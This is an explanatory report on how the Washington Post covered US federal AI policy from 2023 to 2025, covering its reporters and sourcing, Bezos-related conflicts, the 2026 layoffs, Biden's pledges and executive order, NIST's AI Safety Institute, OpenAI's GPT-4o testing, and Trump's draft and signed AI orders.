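# The Washington Post's reporting on US federal AI policy, 2023 to 2026

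## The Post's reporters, sources and commercial interests

The Washington Post is a daily newspaper in Washington, D.C., owned since 2013 by Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. Its reporters have followed federal policy on artificial intelligence closely since July 2023, when the Biden White House announced safety pledges by seven AI companies. Their coverage continued through a change of administration and into the 2026 disputes over whether the government should test new models before their public release.

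This reporting consists of bylined news articles about the White House, the federal agencies, and the companies and groups that lobby them on AI. A separate opinion department, under its own editor, writes the editorials, which state the Post's official view. News articles and editorials are easy to confuse, and much of the recent public criticism of Bezos's influence on the paper concerns the editorials.

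### The reporters

Five reporters stand out in this coverage, but only Cat Zakrzewski was certainly still at the paper in August 2026. Her byline, dated August 13, is on *White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt to leave administration* (2026). She also wrote the Post's report on the 2023 pledges. She had covered relations between Silicon Valley and Washington policymakers for six years when she moved to the White House team in January 2025, according to *Zakrzewski joining Washington Post White House team* (Roush, 2025), a notice on the trade site Talking Biz News. The move came in the week Donald Trump returned to office.

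Cristiano Lima-Strong co-wrote The Post's technology policy newsletter, Tech Brief. He left in February 2025 for Tech Policy Press (Roush, 2025, *Washington Post's Lima-Strong joining Tech Policy Press*), where he is now a senior editor (Tech Policy Press, *Cristiano Lima-Strong*).

Nitasha Tiku joined the Post in 2019 and wrote about the people who run Silicon Valley and the people their power affects. The Post laid her off on February 4, 2026, the day of the mass cuts described below, as Roush (2026) noted in *Tiku among the Washington Post layoffs*. By April she appeared to be back on temporary terms that ran through July, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *The Post Tries to Regroup* (2026). It is unclear whether she stayed longer.

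Gerrit De Vynck reported from San Francisco on the large technology companies, according to a 2025 conference biography, HumanX's *Gerrit De Vynck*. Ellen Nakashima covered national security and intelligence, including AI when officials worried about hacking or weapons. It is uncertain whether either was still on staff in late 2026.

### How a president acts on AI without Congress

Most of the federal action these reporters covered needed no vote in Congress. The least binding form is a company pledge, in which White House staff agree on a text with company executives and no law punishes a company that later breaks the pledge. The voluntary commitments of July 21, 2023 were pledges of this kind. Zakrzewski (2023) described them that day as the Biden White House's most ambitious step so far on the risks of AI.

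An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies, which a later president can cancel without Congress. It binds officials who work for the president, but it can compel a private company only where Congress has given the government that power by law. Agencies can also press companies through what they choose to buy. A president may therefore use the same order to command an agency and to make a voluntary request of a company. In June 2026, for example, Trump used an order to ask AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models, the most capable models of their time, before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*.

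Presidents also send memoranda to particular agencies. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes one that called for deeper partnerships with AI companies and directed the agencies to guard frontier models and the data centers that run them from foreign adversaries. Sometimes a White House combines methods. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that it presented an executive order together with an industry accord on September 29, 2026.

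A bill in Congress usually produces a public record of texts, hearings and votes, but an executive order may produce none until the president signs it. Aides write the order, agencies comment on it and lobbyists try to see it, mostly in private. Outsiders often learn what is coming only when someone shows a reporter a leaked draft, which may change or never take effect. Readers therefore depend heavily on how the Post describes its unnamed sources.

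### How to read the sourcing

When an article quotes a document "viewed by The Washington Post", a reporter has read the quoted words, so the quotations should be accurate. Readers can check them if the government later publishes the text. But readers do not learn who showed the reporter the document or why, whether the reporter kept a copy or saw only a few pages on a phone, or whether a newer draft already existed. Even an accurately quoted draft may differ substantially from the order the president eventually signs.

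Attribution to "a person familiar with the matter" is weaker. The reporter knows who the person is and has judged that they were in a position to know, but the reader cannot tell whether they were in the meeting or heard about it from a colleague. The person may work for an agency, or for a company with a financial interest in the outcome. Articles often cite two or three such people, which adds a good deal if each knew the facts independently but very little if they all heard the story from the same colleague.

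When the Post cites a "senior administration official", the reader knows that the source works in the executive branch and has some rank there, but not which agency the official works for or which side the official took in an internal argument. The official may be leaking against a rival. Or the White House may have arranged the briefing on condition that no names appear, in which case the reader is getting the government's own line.

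Readers can judge an anonymous source better when the reporter says why the source wants anonymity. In December 2025, Hannah Natanson and Meryl Kornfield wrote a Post article about the overhaul of the federal workforce, drawing on messages and interviews with more than 1,200 current and former federal workers, many of whom spoke anonymously to protect their jobs or families. They also quoted a White House official who would not give a name but was doing publicity, sending them 19 bullet points on Trump's accomplishments. The article was part of the work that won the paper a 2026 Pulitzer Prize, and The Pulitzer Prizes reprint it. Few reports on a draft AI order can draw on nearly that many people, so the motives of one or two sources matter more.

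Online articles also change after publication. Editors add a denial or a late comment, or fix a mistake, and later readers may see only the newest text. This makes it harder to compare a Post report with what the government later did, because editors may have made a prediction more cautious after it first appeared. A licensed reprint, which is a full Post article republished by another outlet, sometimes under a new headline, can preserve an earlier version. Jewish World Review, for instance, carried Zakrzewski's August 2026 report on the press secretary. But a reprint may lack corrections the Post made afterwards.

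### The owner's interests and the OpenAI agreement

Amazon was one of the seven companies that made the voluntary commitments in 2023, and it has since invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, another of the seven. Federal AI policy therefore affects Bezos's wealth. Newspapers usually disclose an owner's outside business interests when they bear on a story.

In October 2025 the Post's editorial page failed at least three times in two weeks to disclose owner Jeff Bezos's ties to the subject of an editorial, as Folkenflik (2025) reported for NPR in *'Washington Post' editorials omit a key disclosure*. On October 15 an editorial praised the military's push for small nuclear reactors. Amazon, which Bezos founded, had bought a stake a year earlier in X-energy, which develops such reactors, to power its data centers. On October 18 the paper urged local officials in Washington to move faster on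 self-driving cars, less than three weeks after Amazon-owned Zoox had named the city as its next market. The third editorial defended Trump's demolition of the White House East Wing to make room for a ballroom, a project to which Amazon was a major donor.

The day after the ballroom editorial appeared, editors added a mention of Amazon's donation. They did so only after Bill Grueskin, a former news executive now at Columbia's journalism school, pointed out the omission, and they did not tell readers that they had changed the text.

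The Post and its opinions editor, Adam O'Neal, did not answer Folkenflik's detailed questions. The closest thing to a defense came from Bezos in 2024, after he blocked the paper's endorsement of Kamala Harris for president. He conceded that he was not an ideal owner when it came to the appearance of conflict, but challenged critics to find one instance in 11 years where he had "prevailed upon anyone at The Post in favor of my own interests". The newsletter Popular Information quoted that challenge and argued that the blocked endorsement was such an instance, since it hurt the paper's credibility and pleased the Trump campaign. Marty Baron, who was executive editor when Bezos bought the Post, has since said that Bezos "let his business interests get in the way of his management of the Post", according to CBS News. Neither Amazon nor Bezos's communications team immediately replied.

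None of this evidence concerns a news article about AI policy. Baron was talking about how Bezos ran the business, and the endorsement and the three editorials belonged to the opinion side. Folkenflik contrasted that side with the paper's reporters, who he wrote still disclose Bezos's interests "as a matter of routine". This is reassuring about the articles the Post prints, but it does not show whether editors ever passed over a story because of Bezos, which outsiders would have great difficulty detecting.

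The Post itself also has a commercial tie to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and one of the seven companies that made voluntary AI commitments to the White House in 2023. Under an agreement the Post announced on April 22, 2025, ChatGPT displays summaries, quotes and links to Post reporting when users ask relevant questions. OpenAI (2025) said it had similar partnerships with more than 20 news publishers. The Post's announcement describes only this display of its articles, whereas OpenAI's earlier deals with Axel Springer and Time expressly included training models on the publishers' work, as Digiday pointed out. Folkenflik's remark about routine disclosure was about Bezos's holdings, so it doesn't show how consistently Post news articles on OpenAI mention the agreement.

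The Post's commercial interests in AI also conflict. Matt Murray, the executive editor, told staff in February 2026 that traffic from search engines had fallen by nearly half in three years and that AI-generated content was drastically changing what readers expect. The Post gains readers through ChatGPT but may be losing readers to similar products. A critic could cite these interests to predict coverage that is too kind to AI companies or too harsh.

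### The staff cuts of 2026

Murray was explaining the largest change to the paper in this period. On February 4, 2026, the Post laid off one-third of its staff and closed its sports section, its books coverage and several foreign bureaus, as Bauder (2026) reported for the Associated Press. Estimates of how much of the newsroom was cut differ. Tobitt (2026), in *Washington Post to cut one-third of all staff*, cited a New York Times count of more than 300 out of about 800 journalists. Later that month, CJR's *The Washington Post Gave Up on Diverse Coverage Well Before Layoffs* (2026) put the loss at nearly half the newsroom. In April, CJR put the number laid off at roughly 350. If all 350 worked in the newsroom, that would be about 44 percent of it, so the higher estimate is plausible.

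About three-quarters of the 20-person technology team lost their jobs, including most of the San Francisco bureau, according to a report in the media newsletter Status that Tobitt cited. Talking Biz News reported some of the individual departures. The Post let go Joseph Menn, who covered hacking and surveillance (*Tech reporter Menn among the Washington Post layoffs*, 2026), and Evelyn Larrubia, who edited business and technology investigations (*Larrubia, biz and tech investigations editor, departs Washington Post*, 2026). James Graff, the technology policy editor, left at the same time, ending a 45-year career (Roush, *Tech policy editor Graff departs Washington Post*, 2026). His departure may have been the most direct loss for coverage of federal AI policy.

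The Post also laid off Caroline O'Donovan, who had covered Amazon for almost four years, according to GeekWire. Washingtonian (2026) noted the mismatch with Murray's recent statement that technology would be a priority for the smaller paper. Her dismissal left the Post without its specialist on its owner's company, but it is poor evidence of a motive because some 300 colleagues lost their jobs at the same time.

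The Post's politics staff lost at least ten reporters and editors, according to CJR's *What the Post Cuts Will Do* (2026). The closed foreign bureaus had also supported the national security correspondents in Washington. Still, Murray said the Post would concentrate on subjects including politics and national security. The paper was expected to appeal mainly to readers interested in the US government, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026).

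Some rebuilding began within weeks. In March the paper advertised for a San Francisco reporter to cover the AI industry, at a salary of $137,300 to $228,900. The listed duties included covering product launches, corporate strategy, research and investment, but involved government only through collaboration with the paper's policy teams (Roush, 2026, *Washington Post seeks an AI reporter*). By late April the paper had offered fifteen laid-off newsroom employees a "delayed layoff", which meant working through July, and had rehired at least three people full-time, CJR reported. The politics desk announced new reporters and editors in July (Roush, 2026, *Washington Post adds to political enterprise team*). In August the paper assigned Pranshu Verma, its New Delhi bureau chief, to cover defense technology (Roush, 2026, *Washington Post taps Verma to cover defense tech*).

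The Post now produces some of its AI policy work for professional readers through a service called Washington Post Intelligence. Three weeks after the layoffs, the service hired Benjamin Guggenheim from Politico to write a newsletter on AI and technology policy (Roush 2026, *Washington Post Intelligence hires Guggenheim to write AI/tech policy newsletter*). Its deputy editor, Yun-Hee Kim, previously ran the Post's technology coverage and its San Francisco bureau (Milken Institute, *Yun-Hee Kim*). The general newsroom covered the 2026 fight over pre-release review, including in its disputed account that May, with Zakrzewski at the White House and far fewer technology reporters than a year before.

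## Biden's company pledges, executive order and AI Safety Institute, 2023 to 2024

Between July 2023 and July 2024, the Biden White House moved from asking AI companies for promises to requiring some of them to report test results. It gave much of the technical work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. The White House published the pledge and the executive order, so readers can check the Post's accounts against the texts. The Post's later investigations of NIST and OpenAI depend more on interviews.

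### The company pledges of July 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the voluntary commitments on July 21, 2023. Zakrzewski's article that day drew on the White House announcement and an anonymous senior official. She explained the anonymity only by saying that the official wanted to discuss the pledge, which the White House was publicizing. The article gave readers the government's own view that the pledge would push companies beyond their existing practice.

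Zakrzewski gave readers some grounds to doubt that line. In a short version of her article, reprinted as The Washington Post's *Top Tech Firms Sign White House Pledge To Mitigate AI Risks* (2023), she pointed out that OpenAI had already brought in outsiders to test GPT-4 and that Google was already developing watermarks for AI-made content. White House officials conceded the point, according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, but argued that the pledge as a whole would raise standards. The short version also discloses that Bezos owned the Post and that its interim chief executive sat on Amazon's board. It is probably the earlier version, and its tone is cooler. In it, she describes the pledge only as an escalation of the administration's involvement, and the line about the White House's most ambitious step appears only in the longer version.

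The pledge itself, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight parts. The companies promised to:

- have staff and outside experts "red team" new models, meaning test them by deliberately trying to make them fail or do harm
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work
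- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-made audio and images
- publish reports on what new models can and cannot do
- study risks to society, such as bias
- build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

This text is looser in places than Zakrzewski's summary of it. She wrote that the companies had committed to sharing safety data with the government and academics, but they had promised only to set up or join a forum for such exchanges and to work with outsiders "as appropriate". She also listed text among the content they would mark, although that commitment covers only audio and visual content. Her summary omits an important limit: commitments about particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than any on the market in July 2023, so models already in use were exempt.

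The companies' compliance would also be very hard to check. Axios's *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* reported the same day that the pledge seemed to contain no metrics or benchmarks, and that the White House could not say when the companies would report on their progress or when outsiders would examine it. Courthouse News added that it was unclear who the independent testers would be or how they would be selected. Zakrzewski quoted Jim Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, who said that many technology companies had not kept such pledges in the past. Axios's finding is more useful because it holds even if every company was sincere, since nobody can show that a company has tested too little without a standard for adequate testing.

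The Post's article says little about how far the companies shaped the pledge. It mentions a series of White House meetings with technology executives, researchers and consumer advocates, but not who drafted the commitments or what the companies refused to sign. Critics addressed the companies' influence more directly in an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2023). Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, objected that people with a financial stake in AI had been at the forefront of the White House's announcements. The political economist Victor Menaldo warned that established firms could shape such agreements to their advantage while newcomers had no say. Neither described the negotiations, so the extent of the companies' influence on the wording remains unknown.

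### The FTC's demand for OpenAI's records

The pledge has no enforcement terms, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that a company that broke its public promise might face action from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can pursue unfair or deceptive business practices. Eight days before the pledge, the Post had revealed that the FTC was investigating OpenAI.

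Zakrzewski (2023), in *The FTC is investigating whether ChatGPT harms consumers*, reported on July 13 that the FTC had sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for records. She had read the document, and the Post published a partly redacted copy online. The law firm Mintz (2023) counted 49 inquiries in it. NPR credited the Post with the story and confirmed the investigation through its own source (Michigan Public, *FTC investigating ChatGPT over potential consumer harm*, 2023). The published document and NPR's confirmation strongly support the Post's report, even though the government had not announced the investigation.

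The FTC demanded details of every complaint that OpenAI's products had made false or harmful statements about people. It also asked about a bug in March that had let some users see other people's chat history and payment information. It requested OpenAI's procedures before releasing a product, and a list of each time the company had held back a language model because of safety risks. The White House would soon accept companies' promises on roughly the same subject, testing before release.

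Zakrzewski called the demand the most potent regulatory threat so far to OpenAI's American business. That was reasonable because there were so few other threats, but a demand for records does not establish that a company broke the law. She also quoted Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology industry coalition and doubted that the agency had authority over what ChatGPT says about people. One of her examples of ChatGPT making things up was a harassment claim against a lawyer, for which the chatbot had cited a Washington Post article that did not exist.

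### Executive Order 14110

Biden's executive order on AI was the first of these measures to put new legal duties on developers. The Post described it on October 25, 2023, five days before the signing, and Reuters' *White House to unveil AI executive order on Monday* (2023) repeated the account, crediting the Post. News India Times reprinted the full article as *White House to unveil sweeping AI executive order next week*. In it, four unnamed people described the timing, three described a plan to assess advanced models before federal workers could use them, and two expected NIST to lead those tests. The only document the Post cited was an invitation to the White House event. The White House declined to comment, and the sources warned that details could still change.

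The Post correctly reported the date and correctly forecast that the order would ease immigration for skilled workers. The signed order directed officials to speed up visas for AI specialists, according to Dougall and Ostrowski's *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (2024). It also directed the Department of Homeland Security to consider changing the H-1B skilled-worker visa, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The Post noted that Silicon Valley had lobbied for years for easier immigration. This is the paper's clearest reporting on industry influence over the order, though it does not show that any company helped write it.

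The forecast about NIST was less accurate. Section 4.1 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed the agency to write guidelines for developers to red team their own models, rather than to test the models that the government buys. The advance article also omitted the order's main requirement for private companies, which was to report test results. It dated all 15 company pledges to September, but seven were made in July, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) added the other eight in September.

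Lima and Zakrzewski (2023) covered the signing of Biden's AI executive order on October 30. (Lima is Cristiano Lima-Strong, who then used the shorter name.) Their article, which the Indianapolis Business Journal reprinted in full as *Biden signs AI executive order, the most expansive regulatory attempt yet*, drew on a White House summary, an official's background briefing and a draft of the order that the Post had seen. They wrote that companies building the most advanced systems would have to test them for safety and tell the government the results before release.

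The signed text is narrower. Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security or public health. Developers would have to report their plans, security measures and red-teaming results "on an ongoing basis", with no deadline tied to a model's release. Until NIST wrote its testing guidelines, companies had to report only the results of tests they had already chosen to run on dangers such as help with biological weapons. After that, the order called for results from tests based on the guidelines, which may imply a duty to run such tests but does not state one.

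The overstatement seems to have come from the White House. Biden said he would make companies prove their most powerful systems safe "before allowing them to be used", and the article attributes its general account of the new obligations to the official summary. Lima and Zakrzewski cited the draft only for rules on agencies' own use of AI. Axios' headline, *Biden's "aggressive" AI order will make firms share some test data* (2023), was closer to the signed text.

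The Post's article was also loose about the order's legal basis. It opened with Biden "invoking broad emergency powers" and later named the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that presidents had recently used during the coronavirus pandemic and a baby formula shortage. The reporting duty does depend on that act. But the order also uses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, together with a national emergency over cyberattacks that dates from 2015, to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models on their computers. The phrase "emergency powers" fits this second law more closely, but the article does not mention that law.

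Lima and Zakrzewski were more careful about the order's immediate reach. An unnamed senior official told reporters that the threshold for the testing rules was so high that they would probably cover no system then on sale. The signed text supports this. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the rules applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The article also quoted Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, who said it was unclear how much the order would affect private companies.

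### The AI Safety Institute and the NIST investigation

The Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after Biden signed the order, and placed it inside NIST. Its job was to develop standards for safe AI and evaluate the security of new models. The part of the order that gives NIST its testing work does not mention the institute. Because the institute was created separately, Trump's repeal of the order in January 2025 did not abolish it, as Fortune (2025) noted, though his administration renamed it that year.

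In March 2024 the Post published an investigation of the institute's parent agency, NIST, which Data Center Knowledge reprinted under the headline *This Agency Is Tasked With Keeping AI Safe. Its Offices Are Crumbling*. The Post interviewed more than a dozen people, including current and former NIST employees and Biden administration officials. According to a detailed account by the Daily Caller News Foundation, they described black mold, repeated blackouts, leaks, floods and unreliable internet connections at the agency's campuses in Maryland and Colorado. Some spoke anonymously because they lacked permission to talk to reporters. James Fekete, a former division chief, said on the record that his staff used to cover a microscope with a tarp when they expected rain.

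NIST was also short of money. According to Best of AI, a site of automated news summaries, the Post reported that NIST's budget was cut by more than 10 percent, to $1.46 billion. That is plausible, since Government Executive's *Can NIST get it all done?* (2024) had put the budget at just over $1.6 billion in January, with a staff of about 3,400. Congress had provided no new money for the institute. Some people inside NIST called the summer deadline for its AI work almost impossible. The order had allowed 270 days for the testing guidelines, until late July.

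The shortage gave companies an opportunity to supply resources to the institute. The Post reported that Amazon was contributing $5 million in computing resources and Microsoft was offering engineering teams, and that some people in the field feared the companies would gain too much influence over the institute. This is stronger evidence of company influence than the Post offered for either the pledge or the order, because it identifies who gave what, but it doesn't show that a donor changed a standard or a test result. The Post published the finding even though it was awkward for Amazon, which the paper's owner, Jeff Bezos, founded.

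The administration did not deny the damage. A Commerce Department spokesman said NIST was carrying out its duties under the order effectively. The White House referred the Daily Caller News Foundation to a post saying that the administration had met every milestone in the order so far and that none of NIST's AI work took place in the buildings the Post described. If the AI work was done elsewhere, the mold and leaks are weak evidence of problems with AI testing, however bad they were for other scientists. The location of the work is a weaker answer to the complaints about money and staff.

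Most of the facts about the buildings were already public. A year earlier, the National Academies' *Deficient Facilities Adversely Affect National Institute of Standards and Technology's Mission* (2023) had documented leaks and floods that destroyed an electron microscope and forced staff to abandon a basement laboratory. Scientists sometimes spent nights in their labs during bad weather to protect experiments from power failures, according to Physics World's *From national treasure to failing facilities*. Kent Rochford, a former acting director of NIST, told the Post about buckets under a leaking roof. He had left the agency in 2018 but had more recent knowledge of its buildings, having described similar makeshift repairs in Nextgov's *NIST Facilities ‘Well Overdue’ for Modernization, Report Says* (2023). The Post's contribution was to connect these conditions to the AI order and to the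 companies' offers of help.

At a House Science Committee hearing in May 2024, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said the reduced budget had forced her to freeze hiring, take on fewer students and postdoctoral researchers, and scale back some programs. The administration was asking for more money for AI standards and building repairs. Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chairman, worried that the new duties would distract the agency from its core work. Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, said the state of the buildings was putting some staff in real danger.

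The Post's article probably does not deserve credit for any of this. Taylor (2024), in *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*, attributes the attention to "reports" of major problems without naming the Post, and the National Academies study is at least as likely a cause. NIST's buildings were due to come up before the same committee in May 2023, ten months before the Post's investigation, according to Physics Today's *Urgent measures are needed to shore up NIST's crumbling facilities*. The article may have helped bring the problem into debates about AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* later mentioned the "crumbling" offices in arguing for a better-funded testing body.

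### The tests of GPT-4o

In July 2024, a year after the pledge, the Post examined whether OpenAI had kept it. Three people familiar with the matter said members of the company's safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests of GPT-4o, the model that would power ChatGPT, to meet a May launch date. The three sources asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. One said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and that "we basically failed at the process". The article is still available as a reprint in the Sun Journal, a newspaper in Maine.

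The tests were part of OpenAI's new "preparedness" program, which looks for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI confirmed much of the story. A member of the preparedness team, also unnamed, told the Post that the evaluations took one week and the schedule was "squeezed", but insisted that a week was enough. The team had done dry runs and lined up human testers in several cities. It had also agreed with executives that if the results were alarming, the company would release an earlier version that had already been tested. Still, the team was rethinking its approach and did not want to repeat the experience.

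Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, denied that the company had cut corners. She said it had met the White House commitments through extensive internal and external testing, had held back some audio and visual features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future. Both sides accepted that testing took a week but disagreed about whether that was enough. The employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and the article contains no evidence that the model was dangerous.

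The article also does not show that OpenAI broke its promise to the White House. The pledge called for internal and external red teaming of major new models but set no minimum length, so a hurried week with some outside testers could satisfy its wording. The stronger charge is that OpenAI treated its own safety procedure as an afterthought. Jan Leike, who had co-led another of the company's safety teams, made a similar complaint publicly when he resigned days after the launch.

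When The Post asked the White House about the pledge, spokeswoman Robyn Patterson replied that companies had made commitments on independent testing and transparency, which Biden "expects they will meet". She did not say whether OpenAI had met them.

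## Trump's draft plans, the repeal and the AI Action Plan, 2024 to 2025

Less than nine months after Biden signed his executive order, the Post reported that allies of Donald Trump were drafting a replacement. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the Post saw a second draft that November. Readers can now compare both drafts with the orders he signed.

### The draft order of July 2024

The Washington Post's first report appeared in the week of the Republican National Convention, and the trade site ITPro Today reprinted it as *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024). The Post had viewed a copy of the draft and said no other outlet had.

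The draft called for a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology, an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations", and "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and secure AI systems from foreign adversaries. One section was titled "Make America First in AI". The article quotes little more than these phrases, so readers cannot tell how finished the document was or what legal powers it relied on.

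There is less evidence about who wrote the draft than about what was in it. One unnamed person told the Post that employees of the America First Policy Institute had been involved. The institute is a nonprofit whose leaders then included Larry Kudlow, Trump's former chief economic adviser. Its spokeswoman, Hilton Beckham, said that the document did not represent its "official position" and that it did not coordinate with any campaign. She called the draft one of the thousands of policy ideas the institute received each month. Her comments suggest that the institute had the document, and she did not deny that employees had worked on it. The Trump campaign sent a link to a 2023 blog post saying that no policy announcement was official unless it came from Trump or an authorized member of his team.

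Neither reply disputed the draft's contents, but both were fair warnings that it might not be official campaign policy, since anyone can write an executive order for a candidate. The Heritage Foundation, another conservative group, was also developing AI policies at the time for Project 2025, which the campaign had distanced itself from.

The Post reported that more military spending on AI would probably benefit Anduril, Palantir and Scale, which already had Pentagon contracts and whose executives had supported Trump. This is evidence of a financial interest, but the article does not report that any of the three companies asked for the draft or helped write it.

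### What Trump's orders had in common with the draft

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The repeal was one of many in an order titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", according to the law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). The repeal does not show whether the 2024 draft had any influence, because the Republican platform had already promised it publicly. The Post had quoted that promise in the same July article, six months before the repeal.

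Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) overstated Biden's order, as the Post had in 2023, by saying it required developers to share safety test results before releasing a model.

The draft's review of regulations is its closest match to later policy. Three days after the repeal, Trump signed a second order telling officials to "immediately review" everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. O'Brien and Parvini (2025), in *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*, described the order as also seeking AI "free from ideological bias". This review was narrower than the draft's, which, as the Post described it, was not confined to Biden's AI measures. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 came closer to the draft by proposing to ask businesses which federal rules held back AI.

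The draft's "Manhattan Projects" carried over into Trump's later policy mainly as a comparison. On November 24, 2025, he launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data and train AI models for research. In his order, he compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. But the draft had proposed several projects to develop military technology, while the order set up one program mainly for scientific discovery, with national security as one of several aims.

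The "industry-led" agencies never appeared. The government kept NIST's AI Safety Institute, though its survival was in doubt for a time. In February 2025 Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 probationary employees (recent hires with little job protection) and that the institute would lose many of its staff. The institute was especially vulnerable because it was little more than a year old and most of its staff were new. Bloomberg reported that some employees had already received verbal notice. Those two outlets broke the story, not the Post.

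In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that censorship and regulation had been passed off as national security. CAISI kept much of the institute's technical work, including voluntary agreements with developers and tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also began assessing foreign AI systems, which overlaps with the draft's concern about adversaries. Lutnick presented CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in the government. That role was friendlier to companies than the old institute's image, but it did not put them in charge of the evaluations.

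The overlap between the draft and the later orders is therefore modest, and it has simpler explanations than the institute passing the draft to the White House. Cutting regulation was a general Republican aim. The January 23 order named "human flourishing" as a goal, a phrase the party's platform had used in July 2024. Comparisons to the Manhattan Project were also common. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a program modeled on it to develop advanced AI.

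The institute's ideas did have a route into the administration, because two of its leaders, Brooke Rollins and Linda McMahon, joined Trump's cabinet. But they ran the agriculture and education departments. To show that the draft was a source, someone would need to find long shared passages or an official who admitted working from it, and the Post quoted too little of the draft for anyone to check for shared passages.

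### The Action Plan and the lobbying behind it

The January 23 order also required an action plan for AI. The White House invited suggestions on February 6 and received more than 10,000 public comments, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *July 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration* (2025). It published the 28-page plan on July 23. The government's *AI Action Plan* page lists the plan's three parts as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

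Washington Post reporters wrote that morning that Silicon Valley's "risky bet" on Trump was starting to pay dividends, in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *Silicon Valley’s Bet on Trump Starts to Pay Off* (2025). They expected three executive orders alongside the AI Action Plan, and wrote that together the measures would help exports of American technology and speed up data center construction, "advancing the agenda" of executives and investors who hoped to profit from AI.

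The forecast was right about the number of orders and about exports and data centers. *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan* (Tech Policy Press, 2025) lists those two orders with a third, on "woke" AI. None of the three closely resembles anything the Post had quoted from the 2024 draft. A better clue to the data center order was a remark by Trump that the Post reported in its article on the draft. He had said on the *All-In Podcast* that Silicon Valley "geniuses" had told him AI would need more energy. David Sacks, one of the podcast's hosts, had held a fundraiser for Trump at his home, and by July 2025 he was the White House's special adviser on AI.

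The claim that the plan advanced an industry agenda is well supported if it means that companies got much of what they wanted. An Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025) independently found that the plan took up many ideas from technology lobbyists and from investors who had backed Trump's campaign. In its public comment on the plan, OpenAI had asked for relief from state AI laws, and the plan proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome ones. This doesn't show that lobbying caused the decision, because Trump had campaigned against regulation of almost every kind, and many of the other 10,000 comments presumably asked for the same things.

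Two days later, Oremus (2025) explained the "woke AI" order in a separate Post article, *Trump is targeting 'woke AI.' Here's what that means*. He wrote that the order would steer federal contracts toward companies whose models the government deemed free of ideological bias, and that it barred agencies from buying models that promote diversity, equity and inclusion. He correctly presented it as a purchasing rule, since it doesn't regulate what companies sell to the public. The word "bars" makes the rule sound more immediate than it was. The order required agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, but gave the White House budget office 120 days to explain how to apply them.

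### The order against state AI laws

The Post's report on the second leaked draft was much better sourced than its report on the first. On November 19, 2025, it reported that the administration was preparing an order to have the Justice Department sue states that regulate AI. The Post had reviewed a copy, and a person familiar with the White House effort confirmed it, speaking anonymously to describe internal discussions. The White House declined to comment. The Indiana Lawyer carries the full article as *White House drafts order directing Justice Department to sue states*.

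This time, other outlets also reported on the draft. Macias (2025), in *Trump administration eyes sweeping federal power over AI, draft order shows*, described a six-page document marked "Deliberative / Predecisional / Draft", which Fox News had also seen. Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* published the full text and credited The Information, Reuters and Semafor with earlier reports. Readers could therefore check the Post's summary against the draft, which they could not do in 2024.

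The Post's summary is accurate on the main points but seems to misstate the task force's role. The Post wrote that a federal task force would evaluate state laws and identify those that impinge on free speech. In the text that Transformer published, the task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state laws in court. The order Trump later signed assigns the evaluation to the commerce secretary. The Post may have merged the two roles or read a slightly different version of the draft.

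The Post's article warned in its opening paragraph that the proposal could conflict with limits on presidential power. The draft relied on the argument that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over that commerce, and courts have sometimes struck down state laws that burden it even where Congress has passed no law. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, told the Post that the approach appeared unconstitutional. He said overriding state law was "a question for Congress", which had considered and rejected the idea.

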